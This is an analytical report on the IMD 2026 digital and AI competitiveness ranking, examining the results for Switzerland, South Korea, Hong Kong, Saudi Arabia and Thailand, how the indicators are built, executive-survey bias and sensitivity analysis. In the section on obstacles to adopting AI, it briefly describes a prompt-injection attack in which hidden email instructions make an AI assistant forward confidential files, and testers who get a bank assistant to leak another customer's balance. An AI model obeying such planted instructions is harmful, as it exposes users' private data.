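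Other measures from 2026 show no general decline. Switzerland fell from first to third in IMD's World Competitiveness Ranking, which IMD (2026) attributes to a sharp fall in economic performance. It still ranked first there for government efficiency and infrastructure, according to kmu.admin.ch's *Switzerland ranks third in global competitiveness* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland once again ranked as the world’s most innovative country by the UN* (2026) reports that the World Intellectual Property Organization again named it the most innovative country. GGBA, an agency that promotes investment in western Switzerland, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index as showing that Switzerland has 110.5 AI researchers and developers per 100,000 inhabitants, the highest rate in the world and just ahead of Singapore's 109.5.

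Given these results, a broad decline in Swiss institutions or talent is unlikely. The results provide little evidence about whether Swiss companies and public offices use AI as much as those in other countries.

Most of the fall in AI governance probably comes from indicators that IMD could not fully apply to 2025. The falls in AI adoption and efficiency could be due partly to missing data and partly to real change. IMD could settle this by recalculating both years using only indicators that have separate figures for each year. If Switzerland still fell six places, the decline would be real, although still relative to other economies.

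### What the AI governance sub-factor contains

IMD calls the sub-factor "digital and AI governance". Its method page does not list the indicators in each sub-factor, but reports on the Swiss and South Korean results name several that probably belong to this one.

| Indicator | Switzerland's place | Likely form of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory framework for AI | 41st | Possibly a survey question about whether the rules are adequate |
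| AI policies passed into law | 37th | A count of laws |
| Core government systems index | Far behind | An existing index |

How IMD measures the regulatory framework for AI affects what 41st place means. If the measure is a survey question, executives who want clearer rules and those who want fewer may both give a low rating. If it comes from an outside index, the rank depends on what the index's compiler considers a good framework.

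In 2024, two years before the redesign, IMD added a count of AI policies passed into law (IMD, 2024). Switzerland ranks low on this count, but that is unlikely to explain the sudden fall, because IMD should already have had a figure for 2025. The count may come from Stanford's AI Index, which IMD already uses for private investment in AI. Stanford's researchers count laws that contain the term "artificial intelligence".

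The World Bank publishes a core government systems index as part of its GovTech Maturity Index, and IMD probably uses it. The index covers systems that public offices share, such as cloud services and platforms for exchanging data. A federal country like Switzerland, where the 26 cantons run many of their own systems, may struggle to score well on it.

Switzerland does much better in another sub-factor of governance, the general regulatory framework, where it ranks first in the world. This sub-factor covers the legal environment as a whole, and Switzerland is especially strong on intellectual property protection and laws on scientific research. The two sub-factors have equal weight, so this strength offsets much of its weakness in AI governance.

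According to Netzwoche, IMD concludes that a strong general framework does not automatically lead to advanced AI governance. This holds for the scores, but whether it holds for actual governance depends on how well general laws already deal with AI.

### Whether more AI laws mean better governance

In February 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, decided to rely mainly on general laws rather than pass a comprehensive AI law like the European Union's. It plans to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, adapt existing laws where the convention requires it, and otherwise use non-binding measures such as industry commitments. It asked for a draft bill by the end of 2026.

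General laws can already apply to AI. Suppose a Swiss bank lets an algorithm reject a loan application without human involvement. Under the Data Protection Act, which took effect in September 2023, the bank generally has to tell the applicant that the decision was automated, and the applicant can ask for a person to review it. The act applies whether the bank uses AI or a simple formula, so Switzerland would get no credit for it in a count of only those laws that mention AI.

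A count may also give a comprehensive act the same weight as a budget law that mentions AI once. Colorado passed an AI law and later limited it, according to Chee (2026) in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, and an amendment like that could raise a count even though it weakens the rules. The EU's AI Act applies in 27 countries whose own parliaments did not pass it, so whoever compiles the count must decide whether to credit all of them or none.

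The leading economies do not owe their places to comprehensive AI laws either. Chee reports that the United States has no national AI law and that Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules. Yet Singapore is in the top five on governance. In *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, Jones, Simpson and Denney (2023) find no standard approach to regulating AI and observe that countries often begin with a national strategy or an ethics policy before they legislate. A low count may therefore mean that a country is at an earlier stage or has chosen another approach.

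There are still good reasons to count laws. Strategies are much easier to announce than to carry out, while anyone can check whether a parliament has passed a law. A law also binds companies that would ignore a voluntary code, and it specifies, for instance, what a developer of recruitment software must do before selling the product.

The Swiss case also supports this side, because the Federal Council itself concluded that Switzerland must change some of its laws to meet the convention. Until parliament makes those changes, a low rank on AI laws is accurate.

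The count is a reasonable measure of legislative activity but a poor one of how well a country governs AI. A better measure would include whether people harmed by an AI system have a remedy and whether regulators have the staff and powers to enforce the rules. That information is harder to collect for 70 economies, which is probably why IMD uses a count.

Ranks on such a count can also exaggerate small differences. Imagine that six economies have passed ten AI laws each, 30 have passed two each and 34 have passed none. The 34 without a law would share 37th place, Switzerland's actual rank. An economy that moved from none to two would jump to joint seventh. Its standardised value would rise by about 0.7, but if the sub-factor has six equally weighted indicators, its overall total would rise by only about 0.008, so more AI laws would do little to return Switzerland to first place.

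### Trust and algorithmic bias

Switzerland ranked first in the trust sub-factor every year from 2022 to 2025 in the recalculated results, then fell to tenth in 2026. Such an abrupt drop would be expected if the new indicators were included only from 2026. One of them is citizens' trust in AI, on which Switzerland ranks 32nd. Lasting strength in general trust, combined with middling trust in AI, could explain the whole fall without any decline in trust among the Swiss.

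Swiss doubts about digital services were already visible in 2025, when voters approved a state electronic identity by only 50.4% to 49.6%. Bris, the director of the IMD centre, took the narrow result as a sign that the Swiss were less prepared for new technology than he had hoped. Switzerland still ranks first on trust for 2025 in the recalculated table, which suggests that the older indicators did not capture this kind of doubt. But the vote is only a rough guide to trust in AI, because people can oppose an electronic identity over privacy or cost and still be happy to use a chatbot.

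IMD concludes from the Swiss results that technological maturity is not enough to dispel worries about AI, and that governments also need specific policies and better communication. Switzerland ranks 28th for how far it addresses fears of losing jobs to AI, and its executives worry unusually often about cybersecurity. Communication would help most with unfounded worries, while justified ones require companies and regulators to reduce the underlying risks.

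Algorithmic bias is one such risk, and Switzerland ranks only 53rd for the measures its companies take against it. A bank could, for example, test its loan software to see whether it rejects women more often than equally creditworthy men. If the indicator comes from the executive survey, the low rank may partly reflect Swiss managers' high standards or limited knowledge of what other companies do. But Swiss companies also face less legal pressure to run such tests than companies in many other European countries. Switzerland has no general law against discrimination by private businesses, only narrower laws on matters such as equal treatment of women and men at work. Because it relies on existing law to cover AI, the same gap applies to decisions made by AI.

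## South Korea and Hong Kong: what separates tenth place from eleventh

South Korea ranks tenth and Hong Kong eleventh. South Korea does best on technology and infrastructure and on efficiency, while Hong Kong does best on workforce development.

### South Korea's results

South Korea ranks third among the 15 Asia-Pacific economies. 박 lists its ranks on every factor and sub-factor alongside the recalculated 2025 ranks.

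| Factor | 2025, recalculated | 2026 | Sub-factors, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 34th | 27th | Regulatory framework, 44th to 33rd; digital and AI governance, 12th to 28th; public leadership, 32nd to 19th |
| Technology and infrastructure | 7th | 3rd | Technological framework, 10th to 11th; capital and AI investment, 30th to 22nd; research infrastructure, 3rd in both years |
| Efficiency | 13th | 3rd | Practices, 25th to 13th; business agility, 16th to 3rd; AI adoption, 16th to 6th |
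| Workforce development | 24th | 20th | Talent, 55th to 51st; education and training, 10th to 7th; AI readiness, 17th to 15th |
| Values | 19th | 16th | Cybersecurity and AI ethics, 14th to 20th; trust, 19th to 21st; social attitudes, 22nd to 19th |

Among individual indicators, South Korea ranks first on R&D spending relative to GDP and on the core government systems index. The lowest rank 박 mentions is 44th, up from 61st, for attracting highly skilled people from abroad. South Korea probably ranks lower on some other talent indicators, because it is only 51st in the talent sub-factor.

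South Korea's 16-place fall in digital and AI governance is odd. Its first place on the core government systems index should have helped, if that index belongs to this sub-factor. Its rank for AI policies passed into law improved slightly, from 32nd to 30th, so that indicator probably didn't cause the fall. Switzerland also fell sharply in this sub-factor, which suggests that changed indicators are the main cause here too.

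### Why South Korea rose eight places

Under the 2026 method, South Korea ranked tenth in 2022, ninth in 2023 and 2024, and 18th in 2025. IMD published higher ranks at the time for 2022 (eighth) and 2023 (sixth), according to IMD (2023). MERXWIRE's *2025 World Digital Competitiveness Ranking* (2026) lists the published top ten for 2025, which does not include South Korea.

The Korea Herald's *S. Korea ranks 10th place in global AI, digital competitiveness* (2026) reports the eight-place rise without mentioning that the 2025 places are recalculated. It also reports that the United States rose from fourth and Canada fell from first, but the ranking published in 2025 placed the United States second and Canada seventh.

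South Korea's science ministry attributes the rise to the country's resilience and the government's commitment to AI. 이데일리's *韓 디지털·AI 경쟁력 세계 10위…1년 새 8계단 상승* (2026) points instead to the country's third-place rankings in technology and infrastructure and in efficiency. Some results support the ministry's explanation, as public leadership rose 13 places and public–private partnerships supporting technological development rose from 59th to 35th. But R&D spending was already the highest in the world in 2025, so it explains little of the change.

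The executive survey probably explains more. In IMD's main competitiveness ranking, South Korea ranked 28th for company agility in 2023 and ninth in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's National Competitiveness Hits 'All-Time High'*. In the digital and AI ranking, it ranked 46th for agility in 2025 and 20th in 2026. The number of economies changed too little over those years to explain these swings. Companies' agility cannot rise, fall and rise again that quickly, so the answers must partly reflect executives' mood.

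South Korean respondents had reason to be gloomy in 2025. IMD ran that year's survey from March to May, when the country had only acting presidents because parliament had impeached Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. South Korea fell from 23rd to 44th on business efficiency in the main ranking and from 11th to 26th on the use of digital technology, according to *Korea's National Competitiveness Drops 7 Places in One Year* in The Asia Business Daily. A return to normal politics could have raised the 2026 answers without much change inside companies. If so, "resilience" is a fair word for the improvement, but little of it was due to AI policy.

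New indicators may also have helped South Korea. It ranks 1st, 8th, 8th, 10th, 12th, 18th and 25th on seven of them, mostly better than its overall rank of 18th in 2025. If IMD left some of them out of the recalculation, adding them explains part of South Korea's rise. They may have had the opposite effect on Switzerland.

### Hong Kong's results

Hong Kong, fourth in Asia, ranks second in the world for workforce development, fifth for efficiency and tenth for technology and infrastructure. The government's announcement, *港數碼人工智能競爭力全球排第11* (2026), omits Hong Kong's ranks for governance and values, which are presumably outside the top ten.

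Hong Kong ranks first in the world in technological framework, practices, and education and training, three sub-factors that 戴 (2026) calls "indicators" in *2026年世界数码及AI排名出炉 香港三项指标摘全球第一*. It also ranks fifth in talent, sixth in social attitudes and eighth in regulatory framework, according to 香港文匯報's *數碼及人工智能競爭力 香港全球排名第11位* (2026).

If these six are Hong Kong's only top-ten sub-factors, it ranks outside the top ten in every sub-factor with AI in its name. South Korea ranks in the top ten in one of them, AI adoption.

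That pattern may explain why Hong Kong ranks lower under the new method. IMD placed it fourth in the ranking published in 2025, but its recalculated ranks for 2022 to 2025 all lie between ninth and 16th, so the change of method lowered its 2025 rank by at least five places. Depending on its exact recalculated rank for 2025, Hong Kong's 11th place in 2026 could be anything from a rise of five places to a fall of two.

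The Hong Kong government says the result confirms that the city is among the most competitive economies in digital technology and AI. Most of its statement concerns plans, such as a data park at Sandy Ridge that should be fully open by 2032 with 36 times the city's present computing power. That future capacity cannot have affected the 2026 score. The statement also covers existing work, including a public services app that people use more than 220,000 times a day and 30 projects to make 13 government departments more efficient with AI.

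Francis Fong, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told 戴 that the three first places show Hong Kong has solid foundations in training, research and business use of technology. First place in education and training supports his point about training. His claim about research has less support, because Hong Kong does not report a top-ten place in the research infrastructure sub-factor.

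### How small a change would reverse the order

The Hong Kong announcement and South Korean press reports give ranks but no index scores. Neither economy can have scored more than ninth-placed Switzerland, which has 93.55 points. Germany, in 18th place, has at most 90, according to Inside IT. Scores therefore fall by at least 3.55 points between ninth and 18th place, an average of at least about 0.4 points per place.

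The gap between two adjacent ranks can be smaller than the average gap. China Daily (2026) reports that in IMD's main competitiveness ranking of June 2026, Hong Kong came second with 95.6 points and Switzerland third with 95.3.

By a rough estimate based on the weighted standardised values behind the index scores, a swing of one standard deviation on about four survey questions would put Hong Kong ahead of South Korea. If the totals of the 70 economies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, the gap between tenth and 11th place is typically about 0.04. South Korea's rise on the agility of companies is worth about one standard deviation on that indicator, which would add 0.011 to its total if all 88 indicators counted equally.

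Chance in who answers the survey could also reverse the order. Suppose that:

- 99 executives answer in each economy, with the same spread of opinion as in the earlier estimate of survey error;
- 30 survey indicators make up a third of the total;
- the economies' average answers have a standard deviation of one point on the scale from 0 to 10.

If the errors on different questions are independent, two economies with a true gap of 0.04 would be ranked in the wrong order only about 3% of the time. But a manager who is gloomy about one subject tends to be gloomy about others. If one person's answers to different questions have a correlation of 0.3, the figure rises to about 27%.

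The two economies have changed places in each of the past two years. South Korea ranked ninth in 2024, and Hong Kong must have been behind it, because Hong Kong's best recalculated rank for 2022 to 2025 was also ninth. In 2025 Hong Kong was ahead, ranking no lower than 16th while South Korea was 18th. In 2026 South Korea is ahead again.

### Sensitivity analysis

Even with perfect data, the order would depend on IMD's choices, such as giving all sub-factors equal weight. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how to test such choices in indexes like IMD's.

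The handbook distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which finds how far the scores and ranks move when the compiler's choices change, from sensitivity analysis, which finds how much each choice contributes to the movement. People often use "sensitivity analysis" for both. In practice, the work goes roughly as follows:

1. The compiler lists the choices that another competent compiler might have made differently. They include which indicators to use, how to fill gaps in the data, how to standardise the figures, how to weight them, and whether to combine them with an ordinary average or a geometric mean.
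2. Each choice gets a set of reasonable alternatives. A factor's weight might vary between 15% and 25%, and a missing figure might come from similar economies or from a statistical prediction.
3. A computer picks a combination at random, recalculates the whole ranking, and repeats this thousands of times.
4. The compiler reports a range for each economy, such as the ranks that cover 90% of the runs, and shows which choices widen it most.

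The compiler can include survey error in the same procedure by adding a random error to each average answer.

It is important to vary several choices together, because two economies might keep the same order if only a weight changes or only an indicator is left out, but swap places if both happen.

### An example with one changed weight

The factor scores below are invented. Economy A's profile loosely resembles South Korea's and Economy B's loosely resembles Hong Kong's.

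| | Economy A | Economy B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 80 | 82 | −2 |
| Technology and infrastructure | 97 | 90 | 7 |
| Efficiency | 97 | 95 | 2 |
| Workforce development | 84 | 98 | −14 |
| Values | 87 | 79 | 8 |
| Average with equal weights | 89.0 | 88.8 | 0.2 |

With each factor at 20%, A leads by 0.2 points. Suppose the compiler gives workforce development more weight and divides the rest equally among the other four factors. A leads by an average of 3.75 points on those four, and B leads by 14 on workforce development. The two economies tie when

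**weight of workforce development = 3.75 ÷ (3.75 + 14) = 21.1%**

Raising the weight by little more than one percentage point therefore puts B ahead. Few people could say why workforce development should count for 20% of AI readiness rather than 22%.

The next table repeats the exercise for every factor, setting its weight at 15% and then at 25%.

| Factor whose weight changes | Result at 15% | Result at 25% |
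|---|---|---|
| Governance | A leads by 0.34 | A leads by 0.06 |
| Technology and infrastructure | B leads by 0.23 | A leads by 0.63 |
| Efficiency | A leads by 0.09 | A leads by 0.31 |
| Workforce development | A leads by 1.09 | B leads by 0.69 |
| Values | B leads by 0.29 | A leads by 0.69 |

A leads in seven of the ten cases, so the order is more reliable than chance but far from secure. Efficiency matters least, because the two economies score almost the same on it. In a ranking of 70, the same changes would also move the economies around them, and each could shift by several places.

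### Whether IMD publishes ranges

IMD does not appear to publish such ranges for the 2026 ranking. Its method page describes no test of the result after the sub-factors are added up. The table of contents in the earlier digital report from IMD (2024) also lists no sensitivity analysis, though it includes breakdowns by region, income and population, five-year tables and country profiles.

The nearest thing to one is IMD's recalculation of 2025.

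| Economy | Published 2025 rank | Recalculated 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1st | 3rd |
| United States | 2nd | 4th |
| Hong Kong | 4th | Between 9th and 16th |
| Canada | 7th | 1st |
| South Korea | 11th or lower | 18th |

These differences overstate the uncertainty in the 2026 ranks because IMD added AI indicators to measure something broader, whereas a sensitivity analysis keeps the subject fixed and varies only how to measure it. Still, Canada gained six places and Hong Kong lost at least five between rankings of the same year, so a one-place gap could easily depend on the method.

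Publishing ranges of ranks is practical for an index of this size. The JRC's regular audits of the Global Innovation Index, which covers more than 100 economies, give an interval for each economy's rank. IMD has the data to do the same for South Korea and Hong Kong.

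## Saudi Arabia: high places on single indicators and what executive surveys show

Saudi media reported the country's ranks on individual AI indicators rather than its overall rank. *السعودية تحتل المرتبة الثانية عالميا في وعي الشركات بمخاطر الأمن السيبراني* (2026), from the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, lists 12 indicators on which Saudi Arabia ranks in the world's top nine.

| Place | Indicators | Probable type of data |
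|---|---|---|
| 2nd | Companies' awareness of AI-related cybersecurity risks; companies' protection of sensitive data in AI systems | Survey |
| 4th | Implementation of the national AI strategy; companies' adoption of AI; public access to AI | Mostly survey |
| 5th | Citizens' trust in AI; regulatory framework for AI; companies' investment in AI | Mostly survey |
| 7th | AI skills; use of AI in cities; companies' action against algorithmic bias | Survey |
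| 9th | Private investment in AI | Statistics |

The newspaper also reports that Saudi Arabia ranks fifth on the AI adoption sub-factor, eighth on AI readiness, and 11th on capital and AI investment. It doesn't give the country's overall rank or its ranks on the five factors. Other economies hold overall places 1 to 11, 13, 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21, so Saudi Arabia can be 12th at best.

Twelve places in the top nine is only slightly above the average of 11.3 per economy (nine places on each of 88 indicators makes 792 in all). The leading economies hold a disproportionate number of these places, so a typical economy has fewer than the average, but a country can have twelve without ranking near the top overall.

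By a rough calculation, the 12 results together add about 0.21 to Saudi Arabia's total if results follow a bell curve and all 88 indicators count the same. A country needs about 0.66 for tenth place, on the earlier assumption that the totals have a standard deviation of 0.6. If Saudi Arabia were exactly average on the other 76 indicators, it would rank about 26th, but its real place could be well above or below that. In the ranking published in 2025, it came 22nd of 69, ranking 26th for knowledge, 23rd for technology and 19th for future readiness, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Saudi Arabia Rises Five Places to 22nd in IMD 2025 World Digital* (2025).

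Switzerland has almost the opposite profile.

| | Saudi Arabia | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation of the national AI strategy | 4th | 45th |
| Regulatory framework for AI | 5th | 41st |
| Citizens' trust in AI | 5th | 32nd |
| Use of AI in cities | 7th | 48th |
| Companies' action against algorithmic bias | 7th | 53rd |
| AI adoption (sub-factor) | 5th | 28th |
| Capital and AI investment (sub-factor) | 11th | 31st |
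| Overall | 12th or lower | 9th |

Saudi Arabia is at least 20 places ahead in every row but the last. Switzerland still ranks higher overall because it does very well in areas that are not specific to AI. It is first for the general regulatory framework, and ICTjournal reports that it is third for talent and fourth for technological framework.

### Which results come from the survey

On its method page, IMD does not identify which indicators come from the executive survey or give the wording of the questions, but most survey indicators can be recognized by their subject. No statistical office measures how well companies in 70 economies understand the security risks of AI or protect the data they feed into it, so both of Saudi Arabia's second places are almost certainly based on executives' opinions.

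The two headline fourth places probably both come from survey questions, but this is less certain. The measure of how far governments have carried out their AI strategies could come from an outside index. The ranking also includes an AI adoption index, which may or may not be the "corporate adoption" in the Saudi list.

The new questions probably resemble IMD's older ones. The earlier digital ranking had a survey indicator on whether companies deal adequately with cybersecurity. Executives answering such a question have to judge companies in general and decide for themselves what "adequately" means.

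Some of the November results were also not new. Sharikat Mubasher's *Saudi Arabia rises to 13th globally in IMD competitiveness rankings* (2026) reported in June that IMD's main competitiveness yearbook placed Saudi Arabia fourth for public access to AI, fifth for companies' AI investment and for trust in AI, and seventh for AI skills in business. Saudi Arabia holds the same places on all four indicators in the digital and AI ranking. IMD probably used the same spring survey answers for both, in which case the November places do not confirm the June ones.

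### What executives know that statistics leave out

IMD defends the survey by arguing that some issues are quantifiable and others qualitative, and that each kind needs its own data. Perceptions also affect decisions. A manager who believes the rules on patient data are unclear will put off buying an AI system for a hospital, even if a lawyer would find the rules clear.

Executives' opinions can be a better measure of data protection than the number of leaks companies report. Companies report only the leaks they notice, so an economy whose companies watch their systems closely would look worse than one whose companies don't. Executives who have hired security staff, bought AI systems and negotiated with suppliers know things about data protection that a count of leaks doesn't capture.

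Executives can also report changes sooner. Saudi Arabia's General Authority for Statistics found that 33.1% of establishments used AI in 2025, up from 27.6% in 2024, with increases in all 18 branches of the economy, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. At that rate, a figure that is 12 months old is already misleading. The official figure also counts any establishment with at least one AI application as a user, so a shop with a chatbot on its website counts as much as a bank that has rebuilt its lending around AI. An executive can take that difference into account.

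These advantages are greatest for what executives see in their own work, such as whether competitors use AI. They are smaller for citizens' trust in AI. Executives see the parts of the national AI strategy that reach companies, such as tenders and training schemes, but not whether ministries have met their targets.

### Different standards in different countries

Executives in Riyadh and Zurich may mean different things by a score of 5 out of 6. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King et al., 2004), a well-known political science paper on this problem, compared answers from China and Mexico about how much say people had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently voted out a party that had governed for seven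 decades and Chinese voters had no such option.

The researchers also asked everyone to rate the political influence of fictional people described in the questionnaire. These descriptions, called anchoring vignettes, were the same in both countries, so any difference in the ratings reflected a difference in standards. The Chinese respondents also gave the fictional people higher ratings. After the researchers corrected for this, Mexico ranked above China.

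IMD could use the same method. For example, it could describe a company that trains its staff in AI security once a year and forbids them to enter customer files into public chatbots, and ask executives to rate that company alongside companies in their own economy. The following answers, on the scale from 1 to 6, are invented.

| | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the economy's own companies | 4.8 | 4.2 |
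| Rating of the described company | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Economy A leads by 0.6 points on the ordinary question. But its executives rate the same fictional company 0.9 points higher than executives in Economy B, and subtracting each economy's rating of that company from its ordinary score puts B ahead by 0.3 points. The correction works only if people in both economies understand the description the same way and judge it by the standard they apply to real companies. It would also lengthen the questionnaire, and IMD might lose some respondents as a result.

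People also differ in how they use a scale, whatever the question. Harzing compared 26 countries in *Response Styles in Cross-National Survey Research* (2006) and found that how readily respondents agree with statements and choose the ends of a scale differs systematically between countries. Respondents chose the middle more often when they answered in English than in their native language. Scores could therefore be closer to the middle in economies where many executives answer in a foreign language.

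Small differences in how generously executives rate their economies would change the overall ranking considerably. Suppose executives in one economy rate everything a quarter of a point too high on the six-point scale, which is half a point on the scale from 0 to 10. If the economies' average answers have a standard deviation of one point on the latter scale, each of that economy's survey indicators rises by half a standard deviation. The survey counts for a third of the result, so the economy's total rises by about 0.17, enough to lift it from 26th place to about 19th. Asking more people or more questions would reduce random errors, but not this one.

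### Optimism, publicity and the choice of respondents

Saudi Arabia's older results show a wide gap between executives' opinions and test scores. IMD (2023) ranked the country sixth for digital and technological skills, a survey indicator, and 56th for mathematics in PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. Executives may have answered generously, but the gap could also arise because the two indicators cover different people. PISA tests pupils at schools in Saudi Arabia, while executives judge the people they can hire, and most private-sector workers in the country are foreigners.

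The main competitiveness ranking has a similar gap. Saudi Arabia came 13th overall in June 2026, fourth for attitudes and values, and 28th for infrastructure, according to Argaam's *Saudi Arabia advances to 13th rank in 2026 World Competitiveness Yearbook* (2026). The attitudes score relies heavily on the survey, while the infrastructure score relies more on statistics. Managers in a country undergoing large reforms may well be more hopeful than its present infrastructure justifies, and they may turn out to be right. A ranking of readiness can reasonably give some credit for that hope, as long as readers know that it does.

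Official publicity can influence executives' later survey answers. In June 2026 the National Cybersecurity Authority announced that Saudi Arabia had kept first place on the yearbook's cybersecurity indicator. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia maintains leading cybersecurity ranking for third consecutive year* (2026) reports that the authority credited the support of King Salman and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. An executive who reads every summer that the country ranks first in cybersecurity has some reason to give it a high mark the next spring. Such marks help the country rank first again, which gives the authority another result to announce. This cycle could keep the ranking high for years after the original reason for it had gone, but it cannot explain how the country first reached that position.

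Executives may also hesitate to criticise a policy that the crown prince personally backs, even in a confidential survey. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia advances to 13th globally, 3rd in G20 in IMD competitiveness* (2026) notes that a government centre, together with other state bodies, follows the yearbook closely. The pressure would probably be strongest on the question about the national AI strategy, because a low mark there is a criticism of the government, unlike a low mark for companies' awareness of security risks.

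The choice of respondents may also bias the results. IMD (2024) thanks its partner institutes and its own alumni for survey answers. Alumni of a Swiss business school are likely to work for large or international companies, which usually adopt AI earlier than small ones. If they generalise from the companies they know, they will overstate adoption in every economy, and most of all where large companies are furthest ahead of the rest. IMD's partners include both business associations and ministries, and an executive may answer an association more frankly than a ministry. IMD (2025) credits its partners with helping to ensure accuracy and local relevance. Their local knowledge helps IMD find suitable respondents, but it doesn't give respondents in different economies a common standard for their answers.

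### Outside evidence on the Saudi results

The evidence for business adoption is fairly good. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20.0% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. Denmark led with 42.0%, followed by Finland with 37.8% and Sweden with 35.0%. The Saudi figure of 33.1% would come just behind these three, far above the EU average. This comparison makes a high place believable but cannot confirm fourth place in the world, because the Saudi and European surveys may differ in the size of the companies they cover and in what they count as AI.

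Executives' views of AI investment are also close to the investment data. IMD places Saudi Arabia ninth on private investment and fifth on the survey question about companies' AI investment, so executives are only slightly more favourable than the data. The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report also puts the country among the top ten for private AI investment, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks among world’s top 10 for private AI investment* (2026), but this adds little to IMD's result if the World Bank drew on Stanford's AI Index, as IMD does.

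Cybersecurity is harder to check. The best-known comparison is the Global Cybersecurity Index of the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Its 2024 edition put Saudi Arabia in the highest of five tiers with 45 other countries, which is consistent with the country's second places but does not show whether it is second or 40th. The index assesses what countries have done about law, technical measures, organisation, training and cooperation. A country with strict laws and an excellent national response team can therefore score well even if employees at its companies put confidential contracts into chatbots.

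Saudi Arabia also leads the ITU's 2026 ICT Development Index with 99.8 points out of 100, as CADE's *Saudi Arabia tops ITU ICT Development Index for second year* (2026) reports. The index measures connectivity, such as internet use and mobile speeds, and the Gulf states average 97.5. The Saudi score suggests that the country's companies have the networks AI needs, but the index does not measure whether they use AI safely.

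Saudi Arabia's two highest announced places are therefore the ones with the least evidence from other sources. Statistical offices could supply that evidence by adding factual questions to their existing business surveys. They might ask whether a company has written rules on what data its staff may give to AI tools, or whether anyone has tried to break into its AI systems in the past year. Companies could still answer untruthfully, but they would no longer need to decide what counts as good protection.

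### Obstacles to using AI on a large scale

Worldwide, 50.4% of executives named a shortage of technical specialists as an obstacle, and 47.6% named cybersecurity risks and data leaks. These figures add up to 98%, so respondents could almost certainly name more than one obstacle. Executives named cybersecurity risks and leaks most often in Malaysia (66.1%) and Switzerland (63.8%), according to ICTjournal.

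With about 99 respondents per economy, the Swiss figure has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. The 2.3-point gap between Malaysia and Switzerland could easily be due to chance. Switzerland is 16.2 points from the average, more than three times the standard error, so that difference is almost certainly real.

It is tempting to conclude that Swiss and Malaysian companies have weak security. Some may, but executives could name the risk often for several other reasons:

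- They may understand it better. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant that reads it forwards confidential files. A manager who has never heard of this attack will not list it as an obstacle.
- They may have more to lose. A Swiss private bank or a drug company holds data whose loss would cost it far more than a leak would cost a furniture shop.
- They may have fewer other problems. If the questionnaire limited how many obstacles each person could name, executives who find specialists easily would have more room to name security.

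Two hypothetical banks each plan an AI assistant for customers. One hires testers, who get the assistant to reveal another customer's balance, so the bank delays the launch. The other launches on time without testing. Only the first bank's manager names security as an obstacle, even though that bank's customers are safer.

The same ambiguity affects Saudi Arabia's second place for awareness. Executives need some understanding of AI security to judge whether companies understand it, so those who know little about the attacks may give a high mark in good faith. Not knowing the risks can lead to both a high mark for awareness and a low level of concern.

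IMD could learn more by comparing the two sets of answers across all 70 economies. If executives name security mainly because they understand it, those in economies with high marks for awareness should name it more often. If they name it mainly because protection is poor, those in economies with high marks for data protection should name it less often. Saudi Arabia's results cannot show which explanation is right, because it ranks second on both indicators. The useful cases are economies that score high on one indicator and low on the other.

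A shortage of specialists is also hard to interpret. Companies notice it when they try to hire, and those with no AI projects don't need AI engineers, so it may be most common where demand for AI is growing fastest. In both cases, it would be clearer to ask respondents whether their company delayed or cancelled an AI project in the past year, and whether the reason was security, staff or something else.

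## Thailand and Luxembourg: how national bodies use the results

Thailand ranks 43rd and Luxembourg 32nd. The Thailand Management Association (TMA) and the Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce commented on the results on the day of publication. Both business organisations help produce the ranking as IMD partner institutes, and both use it to argue for policy changes.

### Thailand's results

The TMA's release lists Thailand's places on every factor and sub-factor.

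| Factor | Place | Sub-factors |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 55th | Regulatory framework, 50th; digital and AI governance, 55th; public leadership, 59th |
| Technology and infrastructure | 23rd | Technological framework, 24th; capital and AI investment, 12th; research infrastructure, 32nd |
| Efficiency | 31st | Practices, 24th; business agility, 48th; AI adoption, 26th |
| Workforce development | 39th | Talent, 35th; education and training, 33rd; AI readiness, 43rd |
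| Values | 47th | Cybersecurity and AI ethics, 58th; trust, 46th; social attitudes, 44th |

Thailand's weakest indicators in the release are the Network Readiness Index (61st) and government monitoring of social media (60th). It does best on investment and equipment, ranking sixth for the market value of IT and media companies, ninth for investment in telecommunications and 12th for robots in education and research. It ranks seventh for the share of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, but does much worse on employment in science and technology. Many of these graduates presumably work in other fields.

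Thailand's 61st place is hard to reconcile with its source, the 2025 Network Readiness Index, where Thailand ranks 44th of 127 economies. At most 43 economies are ahead of it there, so it could not rank below 44th among IMD's 70. IMD may use only part of the index, such as the section on the economy, where Thailand ranks 68th.

The TMA concludes that governance and values hold Thailand back, while private investment in technology and openness to AI are fairly good. The scores support this. If results follow a bell curve, Thailand is about 0.65 standard deviations below average across the six sub-factors of governance and values, and about 0.2 above average across the other nine. Raising those six to the average would move it from 43rd to the low thirties. The OECD also finds gaps in Thai governance. The country has a national AI action plan, but does not yet have the tools to make the government's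 use of AI transparent and ethical.

A year earlier, the TMA gave a different explanation. It blamed weak private investment in AI for Thailand's fall from 37th to 38th (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025, *Thailand slips in digital competitiveness index*). In 2026, capital and AI investment is the country's best sub-factor, though private investment in AI may still be low because the sub-factor also covers other investment. A ministry that set its priorities by each year's explanation would have changed them after twelve months, partly because IMD had changed its method.

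Thailand's fall in 2025 was also too small to need an explanation. IMD had enlarged the ranking from 67 economies to 69, and Thailand had one more economy ahead of it and one more behind. The Nation's *Thailand's Digital Competitiveness Declines* (2025) nevertheless called the fall a warning that the country was not ready for the AI era.

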